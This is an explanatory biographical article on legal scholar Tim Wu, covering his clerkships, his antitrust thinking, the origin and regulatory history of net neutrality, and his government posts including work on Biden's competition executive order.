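# Tim Wu: career, public offices and main books

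## How did Tim Wu become a law professor, and who trained him?

Tim Wu is an American legal scholar and the Julius Silver Professor of Law, Science and Technology at Columbia Law School in New York. He is best known for coining the term "net neutrality" for the principle that an internet provider should not block or favour traffic based on its source or the application that produces it. He has also advised two presidents on competition policy, written five books (one with a co-author), and helped lead a revival of American antitrust law, which prohibits monopolisation, anticompetitive agreements and mergers that harm competition. Most other countries call it competition law.

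### From biochemistry to cyberlaw

Both of Wu's parents were immunologists, and his family expected him to go into science. He took a degree in biochemistry at McGill University in Montreal in 1995. Some biographies say he switched to biophysics, but his CV, hosted by Columbia Law School, lists biochemistry, with first class honours. It also lists a 1996 virology paper that he co-wrote. The laboratory frightened him. He told Hond (2014), in *Rewired*, a profile for Columbia's magazine, that he once contaminated part of it and set the Geiger counters beeping.

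Wu applied to Harvard Law School on impulse. In his second year he took a course called The Law of Cyberspace from Lawrence Lessig, then an obscure visiting professor. Parry (2011), in *Tim Wu Tries to Save the Internet*, dates the course to 1997. Lessig soon became famous for *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), in which he warned that business and other special interests would come to control the internet unless precise regulations stopped them. Wu had taken computers apart since childhood, and hardly anyone in the field knew the law as well as the technology. He became Lessig's research assistant and published his first law article, "Cyberspace Sovereignty?", in 1997, a year before he graduated.

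Lessig also helped arrange Wu's next two jobs, clerkships with Richard Posner, a federal appeals court judge in Chicago, and Justice Stephen Breyer of the Supreme Court. Blackman (2014), in *Larry Lessig Helped Arrange Two Clerkships for Tim Wu with Judge Posner*, quotes a *New York Times* profile in which Lessig recalls this help and finding Wu "unusually gifted".

### Two judges, two kinds of clerk

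A law clerk is a judge's legal assistant, usually a recent graduate from near the top of the class who stays for about a year. Each Supreme Court justice hires three or four a term. According to Good Morning America, clerks do legal research, prepare questions for oral argument and help draft opinions.

Wu told the *Times* that Posner wrote everything himself and wanted a clerk who would fight with him and tell him why he was wrong. Posner described Wu to Parry as more adventuresome and imaginative than the usual academic or lawyer. Breyer had his clerks find out what the other justices were thinking, above all Sandra Day O'Connor, who often held the deciding vote. By Wu's account, Breyer believed it was his job to hold the Court's middle ground together.

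Wu's CV lists his clerkship with Posner in 1998–1999 and with Breyer in 2000–2001, but the second date seems to be a mistake. According to the *Times* profile, he was at the Supreme Court in 1999 and 2000. Hond writes that he left for Silicon Valley in 2000, and the same CV lists him as starting that year at Riverstone Networks, a company there. Ketanji Brown Jackson, who now holds Breyer's seat, was a fellow clerk in the term that opened in October 1999. Some biographies also include a year at the Justice Department between law school and the clerkships. That year is hard to fit in, since Wu finished at Harvard in 1998 and started with Posner the same year, and he lists no such post.

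### Posner and the Chicago school

Wu had gone to work for one of the main developers of the Chicago school's approach to antitrust, which Wu would later spend years attacking. The school, named after the University of Chicago, applied economics to law and argued for narrower antitrust enforcement. It supported the consumer welfare standard, which has been dominant in US courts since the late 1970s and judges conduct by its effect on consumers, chiefly through price and output. Under this standard, a company's size is not an offence in itself, and a merger that ruins small shopkeepers but lowers prices for shoppers passes.

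Posner applied some of these academic ideas as a judge. Hemphill (2019), in *Posner on Vertical Restraints*, examines one of his first antitrust opinions, *Jack Walters & Sons v. Morton Building*, in which the plaintiffs complained of a cap on resale prices. Such caps were then illegal per se, meaning that courts condemned them without asking whether they did any harm. Posner concluded that the plaintiffs had suffered no "antitrust injury", the kind of harm that antitrust law exists to prevent. The practice remained illegal, but people who sued over it would struggle to recover anything, and Hemphill argues that this mismatch helped bring about the end of the per se rule. Posner was less consistent about agreements between competitors. Hemphill shows that he did little to turn his academic ideas on that subject into law, and that one of his last antitrust opinions rejected a position he had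 been known for as a scholar.

Wu noticed the same split between professor and judge in copyright. His 2019 essay *On Posner on Copyright*, written for a symposium on Posner's judicial work, treats his old employer's career as a natural experiment in what changes when a scholar who has spelled out what the law should be spends decades deciding real cases. Posner and William Landes had set out the theory in 1989. Copyright encourages people to create works but limits access to them, so efficient rules should maximise the benefits of additional works minus the losses from limited access and the costs of running the system. Wu writes that one would have predicted, from Posner's economic approach, a judge who defined clear property rights, protected them firmly and left people to bargain.

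The cases came out differently. In one, Posner sided with the novelist Neil Gaiman, who had invented three characters for Todd McFarlane's comic book *Spawn* on the strength of an oral promise and then fell out with McFarlane over who owned them. A simple economic answer would have been to leave the rights with the publisher and let Gaiman learn to get a contract. To rule for Gaiman, Posner had to loosen a rule that a joint author must contribute something copyrightable on its own, because it had taken both Gaiman's idea and McFarlane's drawing to make a character.

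The 2014 Sherlock Holmes case is a better test, because Posner himself had made the best argument for the losing side. In 2003 he and Landes had suggested that copyright in famous characters might last indefinitely, because unlimited free use could reduce their value. Arthur Conan Doyle's estate was still demanding royalties for Holmes, although copyright had expired in all but ten of the stories. Posner ruled against the estate, dismissed a version of his own theory, and ordered the estate to pay the other side's legal fees.

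Wu thinks Posner never gave up on property rights for authors, but stopped believing that private parties, left to bargain, would reach efficient results, because he had seen too many of them overreach. Wu admires this and wishes more judges learned from their cases. But he thinks Posner's ruling on one of Gaiman's characters, a stock wise old drunk, may have been wrong. He also doubts Posner's test for fair use (the copying that the law permits without the owner's consent), which would allow copies that complement the original and forbid those that replace it. A Japanese translation of Harry Potter complements the original, yet the copyright statute plainly reserves translations to the author.

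### Where Wu parted from his teachers

Posner and Wu disagree more deeply on antitrust. Posner told Parry in 2011 that communications changes so fast that it is unclear whether anyone in the business really has a monopoly, and that firms cannot stop the technological change that might end one. Wu had just published a book arguing that information industries have repeatedly ended up under a monopoly or cartel. Their main disagreement is over whether a dominant company can suppress or absorb the invention that would displace it. Regulators can mostly wait for new technology to end a monopoly unless companies can do this, in which case waiting is a mistake.

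Twelve years later, Wu took the argument to the University of Chicago itself, saying in a conference interview that people should stop talking about the consumer welfare standard (transcript in ProMarket, *A Conversation with Tim Wu*, 2023). He argued that, whatever its defenders intend, the standard tends to require plaintiffs to prove a price effect in court, even when the real concern is lost innovation or a rival shut out of the market. He also doubted that courts had ever fully adopted it outside collusion cases.

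Wu would replace it with an older idea, protection of the competitive process. Courts would begin by presuming certain kinds of conduct illegal and adjust the list as cases came in. This partly answers the objection that a "competitive process", unlike a price, cannot be measured, because Wu thinks the present case-by-case method is also unpredictable and that rules would be less so. He granted that much of the detail still needed working out over many cases. Wu does not want judges to ask whether a particular defendant is bad for democracy. He said that concern belongs in the preamble to antitrust policy, where a president or an enforcer explains its purpose, and seldom in the legal test.

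The underlying factual dispute is over whether the United States has enforced antitrust too weakly for 30 or 40 years. Wu believes it has, and he named Frank Easterbrook, another Chicago scholar turned judge, as someone who disagrees. Ronald Reagan put Posner, Easterbrook and Robert Bork on the federal bench, and Wu called their influence on the law enormous.

These views place Wu in the New Brandeis movement, a group of scholars and officials who want antitrust to limit concentrated private power as well as high prices. The movement is named after Louis Brandeis, the early twentieth-century lawyer and Supreme Court justice. In *How to Change 40 Years of Policy in 22 Months*, a 2023 interview published by Columbia Law School, Wu said that antitrust should serve workers, small businesses and farmers as well as consumers, and that anyone who reads its history will see that this was its purpose.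 PYMNTS's *The Curse of Bigness Review*, on his 2018 book, calls him Brandeis's "most avid contemporary disciple" but complains that he goes too far in attacking the Chicago school.

It is harder to judge how far Wu has moved from Breyer. Marx (2022), in *Breyer's high court legacy an ideological mixed bag*, called Breyer the Court's most knowledgeable expert on antitrust and administrative law, the law that governs federal agencies, and found him difficult to label. According to *Will a Supreme Court Without Breyer Mean No Justice for Antitrust?*, an article by the law firm Constantine Cannon, Breyer's first four antitrust opinions for the Court all favoured defendants, though the firm thinks his later record turned out quite differently. Two of the four deferred to regulators, one by leaving labour bargaining to the agency that oversees it and the other by keeping antitrust out of conduct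 that the securities regulator already supervised closely.

The antimonopoly writer Stoller is much harsher on Breyer in his polemic *Stephen Breyer's Legacy of Destruction*. He places Breyer among the leaders of a "Harvard School" that, he argues, shared Chicago's aim of replacing questions of justice with questions of efficiency. If Stoller is even roughly right, Wu's objection to a test built around prices puts him at odds with both judges he worked for, Breyer and Posner. Wu has written an essay on Posner's judging but lists nothing comparable on Breyer. In that essay, he does mention a famous paper Breyer wrote as a professor, which questioned whether copyright should exist at all.

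### Virginia, Columbia and the scholarship

After two years in Silicon Valley, Wu joined the University of Virginia School of Law in 2002 as an associate professor, where he wrote the 2003 paper that made net neutrality a public issue. According to his CV, he stayed until 2005, but Hond writes that he left in 2004. He spent the first part of 2005 as a visiting professor at Chicago and the autumn at Stanford, joined Columbia in 2006, and returned to Harvard as a visitor in the winter of 2011. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Tim Wu*, he held Columbia's Sulzbacher chair before his present one. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him in 2017.

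His scholarship extends well beyond the internet. "When Code Isn't Law" (2003), whose title plays on Lessig's claim that software regulates behaviour as law does, is cited in *MGM v. Grokster*, the Supreme Court's 2005 decision on whether file-sharing companies are liable for their users' copying. "Treaties' Domains" (2007), on when American courts enforce treaties, is cited in *Medellín v. Texas*, the Court's 2008 decision on whether a judgment of the International Court of Justice bound Texas courts.

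Wu has published two articles on how established firms keep others out with Scott Hemphill, the scholar who wrote on Posner's antitrust opinions. "Parallel Exclusion" (2013) concerns several large firms that each act to block a newcomer, without necessarily agreeing to do so. "Nascent Competitors" (2020) concerns young companies whose innovations may one day threaten a dominant firm, and what the law should do when that firm buys or crushes them. A test that looks for higher prices is poorly suited to both problems. A start-up with hardly any customers can disappear without affecting current prices, and any loss would be in products that never reach the market.

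Wu has also argued that agencies can sometimes do more for competition by writing rules than by bringing cases. He illustrated this to ProMarket's Chicago audience with the telephone jack. American phone companies used to supply the telephone along with the service, but in the 1970s the Federal Communications Commission made them let customers plug in their own equipment. The change led to answering machines, fax machines and then the modem, which opened the way to dial-up services and home internet access, although people had expected competition in novelty telephones. Wu's other example is a rule from the late 1970s that made eye doctors give patients their prescriptions, so that they could buy glasses elsewhere. He thinks the best rules separate two products that everyone assumed belonged together and let a new industry start. He admits that these opportunities are hard to spot because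 the industry does not exist yet.

Wu resumed teaching at Columbia in 2023 after nearly two years in the White House. Columbia Law School's faculty page *Timothy Wu* lists antitrust, copyright, communications law and the First Amendment among his subjects. In April 2026 the school opened a Center for Law and the Economy, directed by two of his colleagues: Lina Khan, who from 2021 to 2025 chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two federal antitrust enforcers, and Lev Menand, a scholar of money and banking. The center funds research on the laws that structure the American economy and trains students from around the country in them. Columbia Law School describes Wu, who is not a director, as "an intellectual leader in the center's work". He is also writing an antitrust casebook for law students with Khan, former FTC official Shaoul Sussman and Fordham law professor Zephyr Teachout.

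Wu has recently returned to writing about agencies and their rules. His CV lists an article called "General Grants and the Rulemaking Power" as forthcoming in the *Columbia Law Review*. This is probably the December 2025 paper on administrative law by Tamar Katz, Alex Lloyd George, Menand and Wu that the Center for Law and the Economy lists. A general grant is a clause in a statute that lets an agency make the rules it needs to carry out its duties, without naming each subject they may cover. Such a clause may be the only authority an agency has to write the sort of rule Wu favours for an industry that Congress never thought about.

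## What did Wu mean by net neutrality, and what became of it?

Wu worked in marketing at Riverstone Networks, a Silicon Valley company that sold large internet routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks. By his account, customers were using them to block some traffic and give priority to other traffic. On a trip to China for the company, he found that people there were interested in using the same equipment for censorship. "Network neutrality came out of the bad things there," he told the *New York Times* in 2014, in a profile that NDTV reprinted.

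The term dates from 2002, though some accounts give 2003. In May 2002 Lessig encouraged Wu to put his thoughts on paper, and Wu wrote a memo called "A Proposal for Network Neutrality", which Lessig began sending to his contacts in June. The timeline in the Benton Institute's *Net Neutrality* gives the first known use as a paper that Wu presented at a Colorado conference on 3 February 2003, but the memo came first. The full article, *Network Neutrality, Broadband Discrimination* (2003), went online in June 2003, though Wu says in a FAQ, which Totten (2011) reposted, that he wrote it in 2002.

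### The 2003 article

In the article, Wu starts from the theory that nobody can predict which use of a network will turn out best, and that a company already running one tends to stick with its current business. He therefore wants email, the web and whatever comes next to compete for users on their merits, without the network's owner picking the winner. Engineers had built much of this into the internet through "end-to-end" design, in which the network carries data and the programs at either end process it. Wu admits that scholars still disputed whether a neutral network produces the most innovation.

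In 2002 Wu surveyed the customer contracts of the ten largest cable companies and six major sellers of DSL, which is broadband over telephone lines.

| Use that the contract restricted | Cable companies (of 10) | DSL companies (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Running a server or offering content to the public | 10 | 2 |
| Commercial use | 10 | 2 |
| Heavy use of bandwidth | 10 | 2 |
| Home networking | 4 | 0 |
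| Attaching Wi-Fi equipment | 1 | 0 |
| Virtual private networks | 1 | 0 |

According to a footnote in the article, Time Warner was an exception to the server restriction. AT&T's cable business treated connecting extra computers without permission as theft and warned of criminal penalties. Comcast banned virtual private networks (VPNs), secure links that people use to reach their work computers from home. In 2001 it told a customer who complained about the ban to upgrade to a package costing $95 a month. Sprint, however, told its DSL customers that they could run a web server.

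Contracts show what providers reserved the right to stop, which may be much more than they actually stopped. Wu had only anecdotes about enforcement. He found no evidence that cable or DSL companies were using the filtering equipment then on the market, despite what he had seen at Riverstone. Cable companies had not banned streaming video either, even though it might compete with their television business.

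Wu objected to the providers' method, not to their aims, which were to charge business users more and to stop heavy users from slowing down everyone else. A company that bans servers makes its service slightly less attractive, and presumably allows for that in its price. But it does not bear the loss to someone who would have invented a program that needs home computers to act as servers, or to the people who would have used it. Wu thought that even the threat of regulation could make companies reconsider, and Comcast and Cox did tell the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that they had dropped their VPN bans.

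Lessig and another law professor, Mark Lemley, favoured a different remedy, open access, which would require cable companies to let rival internet providers use their wires. Wu shared their goal but doubted that open access would achieve it, because the owner of the wires could still restrict what people did with them, no matter how many providers shared them.

Wu also argued that the internet was not neutral to begin with. The Internet Protocol, the common set of rules for moving data, delivers each packet as fast as it can but does not guarantee when it will arrive. A short delay does not harm an email but can ruin a phone call. He called this bias towards data applications the internet's greatest departure from neutrality. To correct it, the owner of the wires might have to work closely with an internet provider to guarantee delivery times, and a strict open access rule could prevent that.

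Wu's alternative would limit what broadband companies may do without changing who owns the networks. He points out that a broadband company owns its local network but runs the wider internet jointly with others. It may manage capacity on its own network, but it should not treat traffic differently based on where it comes from or which application produced it, unless it can show harm to that network or to other users. This rules out sorting traffic by internet address, domain name or port number, a label that often reveals the program in use.

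He included a draft law that would give users the right to use their connections in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental", a phrase from a 1956 court decision about a telephone attachment called the Hush-A-Phone. Providers could restrict this right only for listed reasons, such as obeying other laws, stopping viruses and spam, protecting security or preventing delays. The FCC could allow further exceptions after weighing their costs and benefits.

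Wu gives the example of online games such as *EverQuest*. If these games clogged a provider's lines every evening, his rule would not let the provider block the game companies' addresses, even if it lifted the block for customers who paid extra. The provider could instead cap everyone's bandwidth or charge more for a faster connection. A keen player might pay extra either way, but when the charge depends on bandwidth, a neighbour who uses as much to download films pays the same, so the provider does not put games at a disadvantage in the market.

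Putting phone calls ahead of email is a harder case, because the provider has to know which packets are phone calls, and that is information about the application. Wu's exception for preventing delays seems to permit this, but he does not explain its limits. He concedes that the idea was new and still vague, and that someone would have to decide what counts as neutral.

### Yoo's case for network diversity

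Christopher Yoo, then a law professor at Vanderbilt, emphasized this difficulty in a written debate with Wu, published as Wu and Yoo (2007), *Keeping the Internet Neutral?*. Wu's 2003 article is mostly about what providers forbid their own customers to do, but by the time of the debate phone companies also wanted to charge websites. In 2005 AT&T's chief executive, Ed Whitacre, asked about companies like Google, "Why should they be allowed to use my pipes?"

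Yoo proposed "network diversity", which would let each network owner handle traffic in its own way until someone proved harm to competition. One network might suit email and the web, another secure shopping, and a third calls and video. If all networks had to work alike, he argued, they could compete only on price and size, and the largest would win. Some websites already paid for speed by hiring Akamai, a company that stores copies of web pages close to users. Yoo also thought that a provider had reason to block a service only if it competed with the provider's own, so a narrow rule was justified at most.

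Wu replied that nobody wants to ban all discrimination. Employers, for example, may fire people who are bad at their jobs, and the law has to separate good reasons from bad ones. A company that sells telephone service for $30 a month has a strong motive to block an internet service that charges $5. In theory it could let the cheap service through and add $25 to its broadband price, but companies dislike changing how they charge. Wu also worried that if AT&T made a deal for Yahoo to load faster than other search engines, Yahoo could win customers without being the better product. A provider that sells priority also has a reason to keep capacity scarce.

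The two disagreed most about whether new companies would build more connections to people's homes. A provider that favours Yahoo does much less harm if customers can easily leave it, but in 2007 most American homes had a choice of only two providers. Yoo thought that wireless technology and cheaper equipment had made more competition possible. He thought net neutrality would discourage it, because websites with guaranteed access to the old networks would have no reason to invest in new ones. He pointed to Google's agreement to build a free wireless network in San Francisco, but the network was never built.

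Wu pointed to Verizon's new fibre network, which cost about $1,500 per home to reach customers who might pay $50 to $100 a month. He said he would bet that the established companies would still dominate in ten years, and they did. In the 2020s, home broadband over mobile networks became a serious rival to cable, which is closer to what Yoo expected, though Verizon is one of the largest sellers of this service.

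Wu conceded that net neutrality was "chump change" in the economics of building networks. He defended it as a simple way to keep costs low for new companies offering applications, and he did not mind whether it was "a code of honor or an actual law".

Eli Noam, an economist at Columbia, questioned how anyone would stop banks and broadcasters from getting the guaranteed quality they wanted and were willing to pay for. According to Columbia Magazine, he proposed a compromise that would deregulate the internet's long-distance backbone, where there was more competition, but require the providers that serve homes to deliver all content.

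### A merger and an auction

The FCC took up Wu's idea early. Its chairman, Michael Powell, told the *Times* that Wu had convinced him, and in a 2004 speech he cited Wu and asked internet providers not to block or restrict what their customers did online. In 2005 the agency stopped Madison River, a telephone company, from blocking internet calls.

But Powell's FCC also classified broadband as an "information service". The FCC has much weaker powers over information services than over "common carriers" such as telephone companies, which must serve everyone on fair terms under Title II of the Communications Act of 1934. This decision has caused trouble for net neutrality rules ever since.

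The first binding commitment to net neutrality came from AT&T, which needed the FCC's approval in 2006 to buy BellSouth for $85 billion. One commissioner had recused himself, and the other four were evenly split. Free Press, in *AT&T Commits to Net Neutrality and Low-Cost Internet* (2006), credited two of them, Michael Copps and Jonathan Adelstein, with holding out for conditions. The FCC invited Wu to help draft the net neutrality condition, according to a 2011 news report, *Columbia Law's Tim Wu to Advise FTC*. He was also a charter member of a coalition campaigning for it (Free Press, *Net Neutrality Saved in AT&T Merger*, 2006).

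AT&T promised not to sell any service that favoured or slowed traffic because of its "source, ownership, or destination". According to *AT&T Merger Contains First Net Neutrality Guidelines* (Jones, 2007), Wu took this to mean that AT&T could speed up video in general but could not favour one company's video over another's. That dealt with the problem of phone calls and email better than his 2003 draft had.

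The promise covered only wired broadband and lasted two years. Some reports say 30 months, but that was the term of a separate promise to follow the FCC's general principles on internet access. The Los Angeles Times (2006) reported that Kevin Martin, by then the FCC's chairman, and his fellow Republican Deborah Tate called the condition unnecessary and pledged not to extend it to other companies.

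Wu turned next to mobile phones. American carriers then controlled which handsets and software their customers could use. In February 2007 he published *Wireless Net Neutrality* with New America, a think tank, and within a week Skype cited it in a petition to the FCC. A version soon appeared in a journal as *Wireless Carterfone* (2007). That title refers to the FCC's 1968 Carterfone decision, which led to the telephone-jack rule that Wu admires. He wanted mobile customers to have the same freedom to choose their equipment. In July he testified before a House subcommittee.

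On 31 July the FCC adopted rules for auctioning airwaves that television stations were about to give up. The winner of one large block would have to allow any harmless device and any application on its network. Columbia Law School's *Wu's Paper on Broader Wireless Access Lauded by FCC* (2007) reports that Copps praised the paper's "immediate and forceful influence on policy". But the FCC did not require the winner to sell network access to rivals at wholesale, and Free Press, in *Spectrum Auction Won't Bring Needed Broadband Competition* (2007), called the decision a step back for competition. Bidding opened in January 2008. The telecoms blog Telefrieden concluded that the results had entrenched AT&T and Verizon. Customers gained more freedom to choose their phones, but no new national carrier emerged.

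### The FCC's rules since 2010

In 2008 the FCC found that Comcast had violated net neutrality principles by interfering with file sharing. Wu and four other law professors supported the agency in court, according to Columbia Law School's *Professor Tim Wu Backs FCC in Case against Comcast* (2009). The FCC lost the case in April 2010. President Obama's FCC chairman, Julius Genachowski, had already proposed formal rules, which Wu welcomed. The FCC adopted a set of rules in December 2010.

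Verizon sued, and in January 2014 the D.C. Circuit (2014), the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, struck down the main parts of the FCC's rules. The judges accepted that the agency had some power over broadband and sound reasons for wanting an open internet. But they ruled that it could not regulate broadband providers as common carriers after classifying them as something else.

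The next chairman, Tom Wheeler, proposed weaker rules that would have let websites pay for faster delivery. Wu argued publicly for using Title II. Collier reports in *Tim Wu, 'father of net neutrality,' dishes on Internet Slowdown Day* that Wu said in September 2014 it was time for Wheeler "to hear the wakeup call". Other people did much of the organising. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the lawyer Marvin Ammori collected 150 signatures from technology companies for a letter against Wheeler's plan, and the Stanford law professor Barbara van Schewick travelled to Washington every month to lobby the FCC. Obama called for Title II that November.

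In February 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband under Title II and banned providers from blocking or slowing lawful content and from charging websites for priority. The rules also covered mobile internet, which the AT&T condition had left out. When the industry sued, Wu filed a brief arguing that the court should defer to the FCC, according to Columbia Law School's *Professor Tim Wu Files Amicus Brief in Net Neutrality Case* (2015). The D.C. Circuit upheld the rules in full in June 2016.

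Under President Trump's first FCC chairman, Ajit Pai, the agency voted in December 2017 to repeal the net neutrality rules. It released the order in January 2018, so some sources date the repeal to 2018. Wu opposed the plan in an essay that the history site Bunk republished as *How the FCC's Net Neutrality Plan Breaks With 50 Years of History*. He argued that the FCC had protected online services from the owners of the wires since the 1970s, and that the repeal was the radical step. The International Center for Law & Economics, which opposes Title II regulation, argues that competition and consumer protection law can deal with any abuses after they happen.

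President Biden's 2021 executive order, which Wu helped write, encouraged the FCC to restore the rules. The agency had no Democratic majority until September 2023, and by then Wu was back at Columbia. It voted 3–2 on 25 April 2024 to return broadband to Title II, and the industry sued again. The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the new rules before they took effect and struck them down on 2 January 2025.

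The Sixth Circuit held that broadband is an information service under the Communications Act, so the FCC cannot apply Title II to it. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit had deferred to the agency's reading of the law, as Wu had urged. But the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in June 2024, so the Sixth Circuit interpreted the law itself. The groups defending the rules chose not to appeal to the Supreme Court.

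As of late 2026 there is no federal net neutrality rule, and bringing one back would probably take an act of Congress or a Supreme Court decision. Some states have their own rules. California's 2018 law bans internet providers from blocking or slowing traffic, and from taking payment to prioritise services or exempt them from data caps. Washington has a similar law, and a few other states require neutrality from companies that want government contracts. The FCC tried to forbid such laws when it repealed its own rules. The D.C. Circuit rejected that blanket ban in 2019 because the agency had given up the authority needed to override the states. Another appeals court let California's law stand in 2022.

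## What did Wu do in government and in politics?

In February 2011, two months after the FCC adopted its net neutrality rules, Wu went to work for a different regulator, the FTC. He later worked for the New York attorney general and twice for the National Economic Council (NEC), the White House office that coordinates the president's economic policy. He also ran for office once and lost.

### The FTC, 2011–2012

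Wu joined the Federal Trade Commission on 14 February 2011 as a senior adviser in its Office of Policy Planning, according to Columbia Law School's *Professor Tim Wu Named Advisor to Federal Trade Commission* (2011). The office works on long-range policy and advises staff on cases that raise new legal issues. Wu led an internal working group on antitrust and privacy. Every week he brought together lawyers, economists and computer scientists, including the heads of the agency's enforcement divisions, to discuss companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon. These companies run platforms, which connect groups such as buyers and sellers and set the terms on which they deal. He told Columbia News, in *Tim Wu Reflects on His Year Helping Shape Internet Policy*, that the basic question was what, if anything, the government should do about their power.

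Wu also worked on investigations, but the FTC keeps that work confidential, so it is hard to tell how much he influenced them. In 2011 the agency began an antitrust investigation of Google and reached its first major privacy settlement with Facebook. It closed its investigation of Google's search business in January 2013 without suing.

Wu's CV dates his FTC post to 2011–2013. But Columbia News reports that he spent one year there and was back at the university in 2012, and the Benton Institute's *FTC names Internet privacy expert as senior adviser* reports that another law professor, Paul Ohm, would start in a similar role in August 2012. Wu had probably left by the spring of 2012.

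### The 2014 campaign

In June 2014 Zephyr Teachout, a Fordham law professor who is now one of Wu's casebook co-authors, was about to challenge Governor Andrew Cuomo in New York's Democratic primary. Her campaign manager told her to "think Internet" when she chose a running mate. She asked Wu, whom she had met at a conference in Hungary in 2006 and with whom she had written a paper. According to Hond, Wu accepted eagerly, though he had planned to spend the summer sailing, fishing and working on a book.

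Wu ran for lieutenant governor, a largely ceremonial job that involves presiding over the state senate and breaking ties. He wanted to turn it into a public advocate's office, free to criticise the governor. His opponent was Kathy Hochul, a former congresswoman from Buffalo whom Cuomo had picked. New York Democrats vote for the two offices separately in the primary, so Wu could have won while Teachout lost, which would have put him on the November ticket with Cuomo.

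Wu campaigned against concentrated private power, and his favourite example was Comcast's plan to buy Time Warner Cable. He compared Time Warner's average bill of $105 with Comcast's $156 and warned that the merger would cost New York customers $1.6 billion a year. The state's Public Service Commission had the power to block it. He and Teachout also attacked corruption in the state government, opposed fracking and supported tuition aid for undocumented immigrants. Wu compared entrenched politicians to monopolists, who at some point stop improving the product and start trying to destroy their competitors. Cuomo's campaign, which had about a hundred times as much money as Teachout's, argued unsuccessfully in court that she did not meet the residency requirement.

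In late August the *New York Times* editorial board endorsed Wu for lieutenant governor but nobody for governor. It criticised Hochul's votes against Obama's health care law and her record on immigration and the environment. Party leaders then rallied to Hochul. New York City's mayor, Bill de Blasio, endorsed her, and Hillary Clinton recorded a phone message supporting her. Hochul never debated Wu, though they appeared one after the other on a radio show the day before the vote.

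On 9 September Hochul won by about 60% to 40%. Wu told his supporters that he had carried twenty counties with one paid employee. He did better than Teachout, who took about a third of the vote against Cuomo. Comcast dropped the merger in April 2015, after federal regulators objected to it. Hochul became governor in 2021, when Cuomo resigned. Wu has not run again, although his name came up as a possible candidate for state attorney general in 2018.

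### The broadband speed case

A year after the primary, New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, hired Wu as senior enforcement counsel and special adviser. Columbia Law School's *Professor Tim Wu Appointed Special Advisor to NY Attorney General* (2015) dates the announcement to 14 September 2015. Schneiderman's office soon wrote to Verizon, Cablevision and Time Warner Cable to ask whether customers were getting the internet speeds the companies advertised. Wu helped to examine the data, according to Techdirt's *New York AG Sues Charter For Slow Broadband Speeds* (2017).

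Wu left for the White House in August 2016, months before Schneiderman filed the lawsuit that followed. Some profiles credit Wu with launching the suit, but it is fairer to credit him with helping to run the inquiry behind it. *NY attorney general sues internet provider over speed claims* (2017) dates the filing to late on Tuesday 31 January 2017, while Fortune's *New York Sues Charter Over Internet Speeds* (2017), a Reuters story, dates it to the next day, Wednesday.

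The defendant was Charter, which had bought Time Warner Cable in 2016 and renamed it Spectrum. It had 2.5 million customers in the state. Schneiderman alleged that since 2012 the company had sold a premium plan with speeds up to 70% slower than advertised, and that some customers' Wi-Fi was more than 80% slower. He also accused it of promising reliable access to Netflix, Facebook and online games that it knew it could not deliver. In December 2018 Charter settled for $174.2 million, including $62.5 million in refunds to more than 700,000 customers. Most of the rest was free streaming and television channels. The case rested on state law against deceptive advertising, so it did not depend on how the FCC classified broadband, an issue that had defeated many net neutrality rules.

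### The Obama White House, 2016–2017

Wu's first period at the NEC covered only the last months of Obama's presidency, and little of what he did there is on the public record. Obama had already signed an order in April 2016 asking agencies to look for ways to increase competition. Wu later credited Obama and his chief economist, Jason Furman, with starting the approach that Biden expanded. In October 2016, the antitrust agencies published guidance warning employers against agreements to hold down wages or not to hire each other's staff.

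Wu thought that Obama's officials had failed to explain their work to the public. They "sometimes assumed that people would get what we were doing", he told a ProMarket audience in Chicago in 2023. In the Biden administration, he and his colleagues tried to avoid this by giving the president issues he would enjoy talking about, such as hidden "junk fees" and airline seating, alongside technical work such as the merger guidelines.

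### Writing Executive Order 14036

Wu confirmed on 5 March 2021 that he was joining the Biden White House (The Washington Times, 2021), where he became special assistant to the president for technology and competition policy. Brian Deese directed the National Economic Council (NEC), and his deputy, Bharat Ramamurti, oversaw Wu's area. Hannah Garden-Monheit also worked on the competition order and took over Wu's antitrust work when he left. Bloomberg News' *Biden Adviser Tim Wu to Leave After Shaping Antitrust Policy* calls Wu the order's "key architect", while McCabe's *An architect of Biden's antitrust push Is leaving the White House* calls him "an author" of it, which leaves room for other authors.

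McCabe also places Wu in a "troika" with Lina Khan at the FTC and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division. Khan and Kanter, not Wu, decided which companies to sue. Khan became FTC chair only three weeks before Biden signed the order, and Kanter took office four months after it.

Wu and his colleagues worked from an internal memo they called "the grand unified theory of antitrust revival". They wanted the president to declare his own antitrust policy, and agencies across the government to promote competition in the industries they regulated. They also wanted to appoint committed enforcers, put competition experts in other agencies, and pay more attention to antitrust when choosing judges. The executive order dealt with the first two aims.

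Congress has given competition powers to many agencies besides the FTC and the Justice Department. The Packers and Stockyards Act of 1921, for example, lets the Department of Agriculture police meat companies in ways that go beyond the ordinary antitrust laws. Wu found that agencies often didn't use such powers, because they lacked expertise or because doing so would anger the industry. By his account, one official compared enforcing a certain law to standing on a landmine, and Wu offered to have the White House stand on it instead. He reasoned that if the White House took on enough industries at once, each would have to wait its turn to complain.

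Biden had not been, in Wu's words, "an antitrust true believer" in Congress. Wu told Columbia Law School that he won Biden over with concrete examples. One was a waitress at Denny's who cannot take a better offer from the diner across the street because she has signed a non-compete clause, a promise not to work for a competitor after leaving. Labour unions and farmers angry about the power of the meat companies also supported the new policy, although courts had once used antitrust law against unions.

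Biden signed the order on 9 July 2021. By the usual count, it contained 72 initiatives for more than a dozen agencies. The White House's *Executive Order 14036* (2021) also set up a Competition Council, chaired by the NEC's director, with eight cabinet members and the head of the office that reviews federal regulations. The council was to meet every six months. Wu had pushed for the president to attend, because people take a task more seriously when they know they will have to report to him on it. Biden barred the council from discussing current or planned enforcement actions.

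Biden could not command every agency. He could tell cabinet secretaries what they "shall" do because he could fire them. But the FTC is an independent agency, and since 1935 the courts had accepted that Congress could stop presidents from firing its commissioners over policy, so Biden "encouraged" its chair to consider making a rule on non-compete clauses. Many of his commands to the secretaries were also gentle. He ordered the agriculture secretary only to consider new rules on the treatment of farmers, since Congress had left that decision to the department. He could have fired the attorney general too, but he merely "encouraged" him to enforce the antitrust laws vigorously, presumably out of respect for the Justice Department's tradition of deciding its own cases.

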